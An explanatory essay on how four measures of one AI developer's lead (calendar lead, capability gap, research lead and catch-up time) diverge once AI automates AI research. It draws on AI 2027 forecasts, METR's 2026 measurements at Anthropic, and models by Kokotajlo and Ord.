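# Calendar Lead and Research Lead When AI Automates AI Research

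## What a lead in AI development is, and four ways to measure it

A lead in AI development is the advantage one developer has over the next because it reaches a given level of AI capability sooner. The developers may be companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or countries, and people usually state the lead in months. Months are a good enough unit while everyone progresses at a steady pace. They become ambiguous once AI systems start doing AI research, because the pace then changes, perhaps by a large factor.

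Suppose developer A is three months ahead of developer B. A's AI systems have just become good enough to take over most of its AI research, and its progress speeds up. B is where A was three months ago. A's lead may still be three months, since B may reach the same point three months from now. It may also be years, because A could do in those three months what its human researchers would have needed years to do. Another measure is how long B would take to catch up if A stopped work today, which could be shorter or longer than three months. People can agree on all the facts and still give these different answers, because they mean different things by "ahead".

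### Compute and software

Developers get more capable AI systems from compute and software. Compute is the chips, and the time on them, used to train models, run experiments and operate AI systems, including those that do research. Software is the algorithms, training data, code and working methods that determine how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. The research organisation Epoch AI explains in its newsletter how to put both on one scale. If a new training method gets the same result as the old one with half the computation, a developer that keeps all its chips busy is in the same position as one with twice as many chips and the old method. Researchers multiply physical compute by this efficiency gain and call the product effective compute.

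Software has improved quickly, though nobody knows the rate precisely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That is a factor of about 2.5 a year (own arithmetic). The figure tracks a single, fairly low level of performance, and the paper notes that a fuller account would also cover what models can do after the initial training. The Epoch AI newsletter tries to include all stages of training. Its author's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

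The two sources also respond to research at different speeds. Better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a developer can use a better AI system for the next round of research almost immediately. For this reason, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software, and the claim that a few months could turn into years is mostly about software.

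### What it means to automate AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code and assembling the data), running the experiments, and analysing the results. The degree of automation can vary. A company may use AI only to suggest hypotheses, or it may hand all of these jobs to teams of AI systems and leave people to check the work.

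Practice in 2026 lies between these extremes. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, compared with low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that by August AI was completing 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% earlier in the year. Anthropic measured both figures itself, and writing code is the part of the chain that AI systems took over most easily.

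Forecasters therefore mark out milestones along the way. The most widely used set comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines the main ones as follows:

- An Automated Coder can do all of a developer's coding work and so replace its entire programming staff.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher can do all of the research, which makes every human researcher at the company obsolete.
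- A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, inside and outside AI research.

The Superhuman AI Researcher differs from the Automated Coder in research taste, the group's term for skill at choosing directions, picking worthwhile experiments, and learning the right lesson from the results. Automated coding lets a team carry out its experiments faster, while automated taste improves its choice of experiments, which matters more when compute limits how many it can run. In August 2026, the group's members gave median dates for the Automated Coder ranging from 2027 to 2030, each with wide uncertainty.

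These definitions concern what AI could replace, rather than whom a company still employs. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) defines the Automated Coder as the point at which companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Cunningham and colleagues make the same distinction with the term "automatability", which means that AI can make improvements on its own at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost, whether or not people keep their jobs. They add that even complete automation does not guarantee that progress keeps accelerating, because new ideas may become harder to find, or compute or data may run short.

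In the running example, month 0 is the day A's systems take over most of the research. Their abilities that day are somewhere between those of the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher.

### Four distances between two curves

Consider a chart of AI capability over time, with one rising line for developer A and another for developer B. The scale is set so that each developer gained one point a month before automation. At month 0, A is at 100 and B is at 97. These numbers are illustrative.

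The **calendar lead** is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. On the chart, it is the horizontal distance from B's present position back to A's line. A was at 97 three months ago, so the calendar lead is three months.

The **capability gap** is the vertical distance between the two lines at one moment, here three points.

The **research lead** is that same vertical distance, measured in years of progress at the pace before automation. At 12 points a year, a three-point gap is a research lead of a quarter of a year.

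The **catch-up time** is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped now. B gains one point a month, so it would need three months.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of two rival AI powers, separates calendar lag, capability gap and catch-up time in the same way. The research lead has less exact precedent, but people often measure progress in years at the old pace. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely AI was to advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Their estimate rose to 18% in scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

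At a steady pace all four measures give the same three months, which is why a single number has usually been enough. Suppose A's research speeds up tenfold at month 0. Ten is a round number for illustration, though Chan, Winter and colleagues reach the same multiplier in one calculation that assumes no bottlenecks. B follows the same path three months later, continuing at the old pace until it reaches 100 and then also speeding up tenfold. By month 3, A has reached 130 and B has just reached 100. The capability gap is 30 points and the research lead is two and a half years. A was at 100 three months ago, so the calendar lead is still three months. If A stopped, B would cover the 30 points at its new speed in three months, so the catch-up time is also still three months.

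In that case, two measures grow while two stay the same, but the measures can also move in opposite directions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster now at the AI Futures Project, noticed this when he reviewed one of his 2019 essays. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he admitted that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in clock time. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to dominate everyone else.) His counterexample is a leader that discovers only a tenth of its new ideas in-house and takes the rest from public research, which its rivals can also use.

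The same thing can happen to A and B. Suppose that from month 0, public research adds nine points a month to both developers. A gains one more point a month from discoveries that it keeps secret, and B gains half a point from its own. After six months A is at 160 and B at 154. The capability gap has doubled from three points to six, and the research lead has doubled from three months to six. But A passed 154 only 18 days ago, so the calendar lead has shrunk from three months to 18 days. It fell to about ten days within the first ten days, because B needed only that long at the new speed to gain the three points that had taken A three months at the old speed. It has grown to 18 days since then because A moves slightly faster than B.

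| | Month 0, at the old pace | Month 3, B repeats A's path | Month 6, both draw on public research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of A and B | 100 and 97 | 130 and 100 | 160 and 154 |
| Calendar lead | 3 months | 3 months | 18 days |
| Capability gap | 3 points | 30 points | 6 points |
| Research lead | 3 months | 2.5 years | 6 months |
| Catch-up time | 3 months | 3 months | 19 days or 12 months |

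The last entry has two values because catch-up time depends on who produces the public research. If outsiders produce it, it continues after A stops, and B closes the six-point gap in about 19 days. If it is A's own published work, it ends when A stops, and B needs a year to find the remaining six points by itself at half a point a month. Gan's model includes a milder version of this effect, in which the follower gradually borrows less as it catches up with a halted leader. His follower starts six months behind and takes 12 months to draw level.

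Catch-up time can also fall while the capability gap stays the same. Gan considers an agreement under which both powers freeze their capabilities but keep installing chips, with compute doubling every six months. A follower that secretly resumed research at the start of the freeze would need 12 months to reach the frozen leader. One that resumed after two years would need only 5.74 months, because it would have far more compute to do the same work.

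The measures also differ in how easy they are to observe. Calendar lead and catch-up time are durations, so they do not depend on the scale used to measure capability. The capability gap has meaning only on a particular scale, and Cunningham and colleagues say the two common candidates both have flaws. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results. The other, from the research organisation METR, measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, in human working time.

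The research lead is harder still to measure, because it requires an estimate of how fast progress would have gone without automation, and nobody observes that pace once automation has happened. Suppose A's lead of two and a half years came entirely from software. Epoch AI's best guess is that software progress cuts the training compute needed for a given result tenfold a year, so A would need about 300 times less than B. At the two ends of Epoch AI's interval, the factor would be about 6 or about 18,000 (own arithmetic). Two people could therefore agree that A is two and a half years ahead and have very different advantages in mind.

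### Why the choice of measure matters

People draw opposite policy conclusions from a lead in AI. Some want to protect it. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI development, that they currently have a substantial lead in compute, and that their main task is to avoid wasting it. Losing a lead is a greater concern if research automation could enlarge it, and Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. This view relies chiefly on the capability gap or the research lead, meaning what the leader can do that the other party cannot.

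Others see a lead as spare time for the party in front. The AI Futures Project calls the American lead over China "breathing room", which the United States could use to slow down and work on safety without losing first place. That argument depends on catch-up time, which the group distinguishes from the raw lead. It puts the raw lead at about four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers halted, since much of its progress comes from training on American models' outputs and using American algorithms. A ten-month American pause would therefore seem to give up first place if judged by the raw lead, but it would fit narrowly within the estimated catch-up time.

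## How faster research turns months into years of progress

In the running example, A's research lead grew from three months to two and a half years because A spent its last three months working at ten times the old pace. The general rule is to add up the leader's speed over the stretch of time that separates it from the follower. Let L be the calendar lead. Let m be the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI progress runs with AI doing research than it would with human researchers alone. Each of the leader's last L months yields m months of progress at the old pace, and the research lead is the total. When the multiplier changes from day to day, the total is an integral:

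research lead at time t = ∫ m(s) ds, for s from t − L to t

If the multiplier is constant, progress equals calendar time times the multiplier. Three months at 4 times the old pace produce 12 months of progress, and three months at 10 times produce the 30 months of the running example. If the multiplier rises, calendar time is multiplied by its average instead. For example, the multiplier might rise exponentially from 5 to 10 over the three months, growing by the same percentage every day. Its average is then the difference between the two values divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio, which is 5 / 0.693, or about 7.2. Three months at that average produce 21.6 months of progress, or about 1.8 years. A straight-line rise from 5 to 10 would average 7.5 and produce almost 1.9 years, so the exact shape of the rise matters little over so short a time.

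The sum covers only the leader's last L months. One month after A's systems take over its research, A's last three months consist of two at the old pace and one at ten times that pace, which makes 12 months of progress. After two months the sum is 21 months, and after three it is 30, where it stays as long as the multiplier stays at 10 and B remains three months behind. The rule also covers the case in which both developers drew on public research and A's calendar lead shrank to 18 days. Eighteen days at ten times the old pace produce 180 days of progress, which is the six-month research lead found in that case.

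The conversion is simple once L and m are known. Most of the disagreement is about m, and some of it comes from people using the same word for different quantities.

### Engineering output, software research and overall progress

A company that reports an eightfold speed-up from AI may mean that its engineers produce eight times as much code, that its software research advances eight times as fast, or that its AI systems gain capability eight times as fast. The same AI tools can greatly increase code output while only slightly speeding up capability gains.

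Engineering output is the easiest part of research to count. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But research also involves deciding what to try, waiting for experiments and checking results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint inside the company. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that don't speed up limit the overall gain. If coding takes half of a ten-day project, making it eight times faster cuts the project to about 5.6 days, a speedup of 1.8 times, and even instant coding would only double the pace (own arithmetic).

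Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies the same limit to the amount of code. If the other work is a strict bottleneck and originally took half the time, code output can at most double, however fast coding becomes. An eightfold rise therefore means either that the bottleneck is not strict or that engineers now write a lot of code they would once have considered not worth the effort. In the second case, the extra code is less valuable per line, so the eightfold figure overstates the gain in research. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions.

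The multiplier on software research measures how much AI speeds up a developer's improvements to its algorithms, data and training methods. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, defines it by comparing two versions of the same company. One uses AI to speed up its algorithmic work, and the other may not use any AI system from after 2024 for that purpose. Neither may expand its compute significantly. If the restricted company needs five weeks to make the progress the other makes in one, the multiplier is 5.

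Overall progress also comes from growth in compute, which AI researchers cannot speed up nearly as quickly. Suppose half of progress comes from software and half from compute, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. If software research speeds up tenfold, overall progress becomes ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland likewise use the rule of thumb that, at high multipliers, the overall speed-up is about half the software speed-up.

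The assumption that software supplies half of progress is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of software progress that range from threefold to tenfold a year, and an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, software supplies between about 42% and 60% of progress on a logarithmic scale. Making software progress ten times faster would then make overall progress between 4.8 and 6.4 times faster (own arithmetic).

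The running example used 10 as the overall multiplier. If only A's software research speeds up tenfold while compute keeps growing at its old rate, A gains 5.5 points a month instead of 10. Three months then give A a research lead over B of 16.5 months of overall progress, more than a year less than in the running example. A has still made two and a half years of software progress in that time, so people who describe the lead as "two and a half years" or "a year and four months" may be describing the same event.

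### How the AI 2027 forecast reaches multipliers of 25 and 250

The best-known large multipliers come from Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast of April 2025. They asked how long it would take, with no growth in training compute, to get from an AI system that can do all the coding in AI research to one that far exceeds people at every cognitive task. They placed two milestones in between and estimated two things for each gap: the human-only time, which is how long human researchers would need to cross the gap on fixed hardware without AI help, and the software multiplier at the start and end of the gap. Their simulation raises the multiplier exponentially from the first value to the second and divides the human-only time by it.

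| Milestone | Software multiplier on arrival | Human-only time to the next milestone | Forecast calendar time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

All the times are medians. The four years for the first gap apply only if the first superhuman coder is not already a superhuman researcher, and there is an estimated 15% chance that it is.

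A short formula roughly reproduces the calendar times. If H is the human-only time and the multiplier rises exponentially with the share of the work done, from m₁ to m₂, the time needed is H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁). For the second gap this is 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10, or 0.30 years. The formula gives 0.40 years for the first gap and 0.16 for the third (own arithmetic). The published median for the first gap is lower because it includes the 15% chance of no delay. In the forecast, 118 years of human-only software work takes about 13 months, from March 2027 to April 2028.

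Under these assumptions, a short calendar lead becomes a very large research lead. A follower three months behind on the same path would trail by about three years of software progress when the leader reaches the superhuman researcher milestone, and by about 18 years when the leader reaches the superintelligent researcher milestone (own arithmetic).

The multipliers are mostly the two authors' estimates, informed by small surveys. For the superhuman coder, they started from a hundredfold speed-up in writing code and estimated its effect on the whole research process. They thought a company could speed up research by 1.5 to 3 times by temporarily putting all its compute on its best project. Running smaller experiments would multiply that by 1.2 to 2, wasting less compute on faulty experiments by another 1.2 to 2, and running more elaborate experiments by 1.1 to 1.5. The blind spots that identical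 AI copies share would reduce the total slightly. The combined estimate was 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10, and they settled on 5.

For the superhuman researcher, multiplying a similar list of separate benefits gave 417, which the authors rejected as too high. They relied on two other methods. One started with every researcher working 30 times faster, then reduced the gain to about sevenfold because each would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought. It multiplied that by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best, then roughly halved the result for lost diversity, which gave 26.

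Their remaining method used a survey that asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies how fast overall progress would go if each member of staff had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast. The answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to convert overall progress into software progress, then multiplied by 2.5 because the AI researchers in their forecast would match the best human researcher rather than the average one, which gave 24. The resulting forecast of 25 is therefore a speed-up of software progress, not of AI progress as a whole.

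The human-only times are just as sensitive to assumptions. The 19-year estimate assumes that the field will have done ten years of research, at its 2025 rate, by the time AI matches the median researcher at a leading company. It also relies on a guess that the superhuman researcher will take five more years, which multiplies the total by 1.5. The next milestone is twice as far away on a logarithmic scale, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 squared, from 15 years to almost 34, which takes 19 more years. If the guess had been ten years instead of five, the same method would give 60. The paper's 80% interval for this gap runs from 2.3 to 380 years. Professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch were also asked how long crossing the gap would take, and their combined estimate was one year of calendar time, about three times as long as the paper's own.

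In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, which they considered unavoidable because there was too little evidence to extrapolate from. They also directed readers to a rebuilt model, the AI Futures Model, whose milestones appear in the preceding section. The old forecast assumed the superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027, which is at the early end of the group's latest medians for the Automated Coder.

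### Why experts disagree about how far the multiplier will rise

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, brought together people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss the automation of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to very advanced systems or slower progress that levels off much earlier. The two groups often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how research works.

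The organisers describe four such scenarios, and each implies a different course for the multiplier. In the "explosion" scenario, AI does a growing share of the work and the multiplier rises from perhaps 1.2 to 10, 100 and then 1,000, as faster research soon removes any bottlenecks that appear. Three months of research would then produce two and a half years of progress at a multiplier of 10, 25 years at 100 and 250 years at 1,000 (own arithmetic). The "fizzle" scenario starts in the same way, but each improvement yields too little to produce the next, and capabilities level off even though AI does more and more of the research. Which of these two happens depends largely on the returns to research.

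In the remaining pictures, people stay involved in the research. On the Amdahl's law picture, AI takes over coding and running experiments but not, say, inventing new research programmes. If the work that AI cannot do made up a fifth of the total, research could never run more than five times as fast, and three months could never produce more than 15 months of progress. On the "expanding pie" picture, every round of automation reveals some new kind of contribution that only people can make. Progress may still be very fast, so the fact that a company still employs human researchers is weak evidence that its multiplier is low.

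Kokotajlo and Lifland think the argument from Amdahl's law is weak because it treats the list of research tasks as fixed. On that assumption, a task that takes 10% of researchers' time and cannot be sped up would limit the overall speed-up to tenfold. But an AI system with far better judgment could choose more informative experiments, so the company would need fewer of them. Research could then more than double in speed even if the tasks that make up half of the work each took as long as before. The main disagreement is over how far AI judgment could exceed the best human judgment. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it could do so by a great deal, partly because eight researchers they surveyed thought that a company staffed entirely by people as good as its best would move about six times as fast as one staffed entirely by its median employees. That comparison covers only differences among people,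 so extending it to systems better than any person requires a further inference.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an outcome between the explosion and the fizzle, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model requires two computations, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Progress is quick at first, then slows as the improved computation shrinks and the other makes up nearly all of the total. A low limit on possible improvement has the same effect. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. A multiplier measured during the spurt would be accurate but a poor guide to the following year.

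Evidence may not settle the disagreement between the two groups. Toner and colleagues give the example of AI systems that struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could see this as a sign of limited general ability, while an optimist could blame clumsy software tools and expect rapid improvement once developers fixed them. Likewise, an optimist may point to the growing share of tasks that AI can do, and a sceptic may reply that these are the tasks that are easy to describe and check. Until a bottleneck starts to slow progress, nobody can easily tell whether it is absent or still ahead.

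The groups also differ over what a year of progress would include. Some participants thought that a system good enough to automate AI research would be good at almost everything. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error, in each new field. If the second view is right, A's research lead could be several years in coding and algorithm design but much smaller in, for example, biology or manufacturing.

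### What the evidence showed in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks show what AI systems can do but not how much those systems speed up AI development, so estimating the multiplier requires evidence from inside the developers. Chan and colleagues raised the same concern about existing data when they proposed their metrics for research automation.

Anthropic's 26% figure comes from an index it published in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used internal records, including Slack messages, to rate its work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). The 26% is work at AL4, one level below full autonomy. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none reached AL5. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company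 acknowledged that there is no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to rate AI's work carries a risk.

The index measures who does the work, which doesn't translate directly into research speed. If the AI-led 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would run 1.35 times as fast (own arithmetic). This estimate leaves out any speedup from people using AI on the other 74%, which may be larger.

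Other measurements come from asking staff, and they vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list a METR survey in which technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI, and a figure of roughly 4 in the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. By October 2026 Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model put their own gain at about 12 times, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

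There are good reasons to give these answers little weight. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. It also cited earlier research showing that people are bad at judging their own gains from AI. METR thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated. If that acceleration happens, A's multiplier would already be somewhat above 1 before month 0 instead of jumping from 1 to 10, and B's would be rising behind it.

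OpenAI has said more about resources and goals than about speed. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 statement that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, outsiders cannot tell whether this is now a large or small part of OpenAI's research. In early September, OpenAI said that its effort to automate research was making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

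Cunningham and colleagues asked how strong the effect would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. Their condition is that the product of three quantities must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which they set at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much capability rises with software efficiency, about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is how much research productivity rises with capability, which must then exceed 1/6.5, so each additional point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure at about 9%, based on reported gains among engineers since coding agents appeared. Research productivity doubles every eight points at 9% a point, and every five at 15% (own arithmetic).

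They call the calculation rough and add that the effect has been getting stronger. Two of them wrote in a research note for METR (2026) that the least certain link is how much gains in capability speed up algorithmic progress, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The multiplier could also be high today even if the condition is not met, because the condition concerns whether acceleration could sustain itself with outside inputs fixed, and those inputs were still growing during 2026.

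The most direct measurement comes from METR's investigation inside Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff, and had access to data on training, compute and unreleased models. METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty.

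METR's estimate is higher than some earlier ones. The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compares it with the documentation for two Anthropic models, which gives a speed-up of 1.5 times or more for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher than the Haiku figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider judging only by public models would have seen less acceleration, and might also underestimate the company's lead.

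The estimate could still be too high. Benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check, and AI may improve faster on these than on other tasks. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. The estimate could be too low for the coming months if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within a year but said it had no confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the work.

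Readers also have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to say by how much. He defended the deletions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

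### What three months are worth at the 2026 multiplier

METR's estimate is a multiplier on overall progress because the index reflects gains from both compute and software. It can therefore go into the conversion without adjustment.

| Overall multiplier | Basis in METR's findings | Three months convert to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | low end of the range | 3.9 months |
| 1.8 | central estimate, counting only the part due to AI | 5.4 months |
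| 2 | central estimate | 6 months |
| 3 | high end of the range | 9 months |

The 1.8 figure comes from attributing to AI 80% of the rise in pace from 1 to 2, which adds 0.8 to the starting pace of 1 (own arithmetic). It may slightly understate the speedup over human researchers working without AI, because Anthropic's staff were already using AI tools during METR's baseline period. On the central estimate, a developer that is three months ahead in late 2026 and moving at Anthropic's pace has a research lead of about half a year.

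If compute supplies half of progress and its growth has not sped up, an overall multiplier of 1.8 implies that software research runs about 2.6 times as fast as before. That is about half the multiplier of 5 that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected at the arrival of the superhuman coder. For three months to produce a full year of overall progress, the overall multiplier would have to reach 4. Under the same assumptions, software research would then have to run seven times as fast as it did before automation (own arithmetic).

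## Why compounding alone does not lengthen a calendar lead

Converting months into years takes the calendar lead, B's three-month delay, as given. Compounding alone does not lengthen that delay, even though A's better AI systems help it build still better ones, so that A is both ahead of B and moving faster. Kokotajlo drew roughly the opposite conclusion in 2019, that B would also fall further behind in time, and withdrew it in 2021.

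### A model of hoarded ideas

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one AI project could get far ahead of the others even if no laboratory makes a sudden leap. He accepted the AI researcher Paul Christiano's picture of progress as resembling the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects advancing together and copying from one another. On the common view that Kokotajlo opposed, no project can get far ahead under these conditions, because it would have to out-innovate the rest of the world combined.

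In his toy model, several projects discover ideas. A project that finds an idea can share it with everyone or hoard it, in which case other projects can use it only if they discover it themselves. Each project can therefore use its own hoard plus all public ideas, and the more ideas it can use, the faster it finds new ones.

Every project can use the same public stock of ideas, so the leader needs only a larger private stock than any single rival to have the most usable ideas. Its rivals in the rest of the world may together know far more and discover far more each year, but none of them can use what the others keep secret.

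The stock also compounds. Suppose A and B both hoard everything, each doubles its ideas every six months, and B is three months behind. When A has 100 ideas B has 71, so A finds new ones 1.4 times as fast as B does. The gap grows as follows (own arithmetic):

| | A's ideas | B's ideas | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 100 | 71 | 29 |
| Month 12 | 400 | 283 | 117 |
| Month 24 | 1,600 | 1,131 | 469 |

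Kokotajlo inferred that the leading project would tend to pull away. In the scenario he sketched, spying, sales and leaks cut a one-year lead to six months partway through. But he expected such losses to be modest, because a company can guard its secrets for a few years more easily than a whole economy can for decades.

Christiano mainly objected to the hoarding. Companies normally license their inventions in return for money or access to other inventions, and spend the proceeds on more research. A project that refused to trade would keep its secrets but fall behind in everything else, including compute. Kokotajlo replied that AI projects had already gone years without a profit, funded by investors or a parent company, and that a government could fund a secretive project with taxes. Neither noticed the problem with the arithmetic of the lead itself.

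### Distance and seconds

The problem was that Kokotajlo had confused ideas with clock time, as he later admitted. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he writes that many readers had attacked this step of the argument but that, as far as he could tell, none had caught the mistake.

The table shows why a growing lead in ideas need not be a growing lead in time. A's lead in ideas grows sixteenfold in two years, but B reaches 100 ideas at month 3 and 400 at month 15, each time exactly three months after A. The gap in time stays the same because B, though slower than A at any given moment, is as fast as A was three months earlier.

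Kokotajlo gives the example of two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one entering three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

Suppose the second car sets off three seconds after the first, and each accelerates from rest at 3 metres per second, every second, until it reaches 30 metres per second. Four seconds after the first car sets off, it has gone 24 metres and the second has gone 1.5, so they are 22.5 metres apart (own arithmetic). At ten seconds the first car reaches full speed and the distance is 76.5 metres. At 13 seconds the second car also reaches full speed, and from then on they stay 90 metres apart, the distance each covers in three seconds. The distance grew because both cars got faster, but the second car still passed every point on the ramp three seconds after the first.

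### Why identical developers stay the same time apart

The result does not depend on ideas doubling at a steady rate, or on any particular form of acceleration. It needs only the assumption that a developer's speed depends on how far it has already got. Write x for a developer's level of capability and f(x) for its speed at that level. Then

dx/dt = f(x)

The philosopher Toby Ord works with this general form in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where he asks what sort of explosive growth AI research could produce. He finds the time a developer takes to climb from one level to another by adding up the time for each small gain, and the time for a small gain is its size divided by the speed at that level:

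time from x₀ to x₁ = ∫ dx / f(x), for x from x₀ to x₁

The calendar date does not appear in this formula, so if f is the same for A and B, both take the same time to climb from x₀ to x₁. If B passes x₀ three months after A, it also passes x₁ and every higher level three months after A. In general, B's position today is A's position L months ago, where L is the calendar lead.

The multiplier speeds up B as much as A once B reaches the same capability. Suppose that in the running example A speeds up a second time, from 10 points a month to 100, on reaching 130 at month 3. At month 6, A is at 430 and B, following the same path, has just reached 130. The capability gap is 300 points, a research lead of 25 years at the old pace. But A was at 130 three months ago, so the calendar lead is still three months. If A stopped now, B would catch up at month 9 (own arithmetic).

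Even the most extreme growth in these models does not change the delay. Some versions of f make capability rise towards infinity by a fixed date, which Ord calls singular growth. He doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, and treats the date as the point by which something outside the model must take over. If A were on such a path, B would follow the same path three months later and reach its own date three months after A's. In the simplest version, where speed is proportional to the square of capability, A would be four times as capable as B one month before A's date and 31 times as capable three days before it (own arithmetic).

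The calendar lead also stays the same if ideas get harder to find. A reader of Kokotajlo's review asked whether the picture changes if early discoveries are easy and later ones take more time and resources. Kokotajlo had not modelled this but thought it probably fitted the same picture. The formula is consistent with his view of the delay, because harder ideas make f smaller at higher levels, and B meets the same hard ideas three months after A.

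Whether the gap widens depends on the scale. In the table the gap in ideas grows, but if capability is the logarithm of the number of ideas, A is always half a doubling ahead. Ord gives the example of computer chess, where Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, have risen roughly in a straight line. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a strength score that sets a player's odds of winning, and that score has grown exponentially. People who disagree about whether compounding widens a gap may therefore be using different scales, but they will still agree that the calendar lead is three months.

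Ord also points out that AI systems improve in steps, because each one has to be designed and trained before it can help with the next. He calls the length of a step the generation time. Suppose it is six months, and B releases each generation three months after A. A is then one generation ahead half the time, and the two companies have equally good systems the other half. If research automation cuts the generation time to one month, A is always three generations ahead (own arithmetic). Anyone who compared only the companies' newest systems would see an intermittent lead become a large, constant one, though B is still only three months behind.

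Ord warns that automating AI research would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. He thinks this would make a winner-take-all contest more likely.

### When everyone speeds up at once

The result assumes that a developer speeds up when it reaches a certain level. A reaches that level first, so for a while A progresses quickly while B still progresses slowly. But when everyone shares the progress, both developers speed up on the same date, whatever level each has reached.

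Suppose A is three years ahead of B and both gain one unit of ideas a year, so A is three units ahead. Then progress speeds up tenfold for both. A is still three units ahead, but B now covers three units in 0.3 years, or less than four months. The calendar lead has fallen by 90%, even though B has stolen no ideas. To keep a three-year lead at the new pace, A would need to be 30 units ahead.

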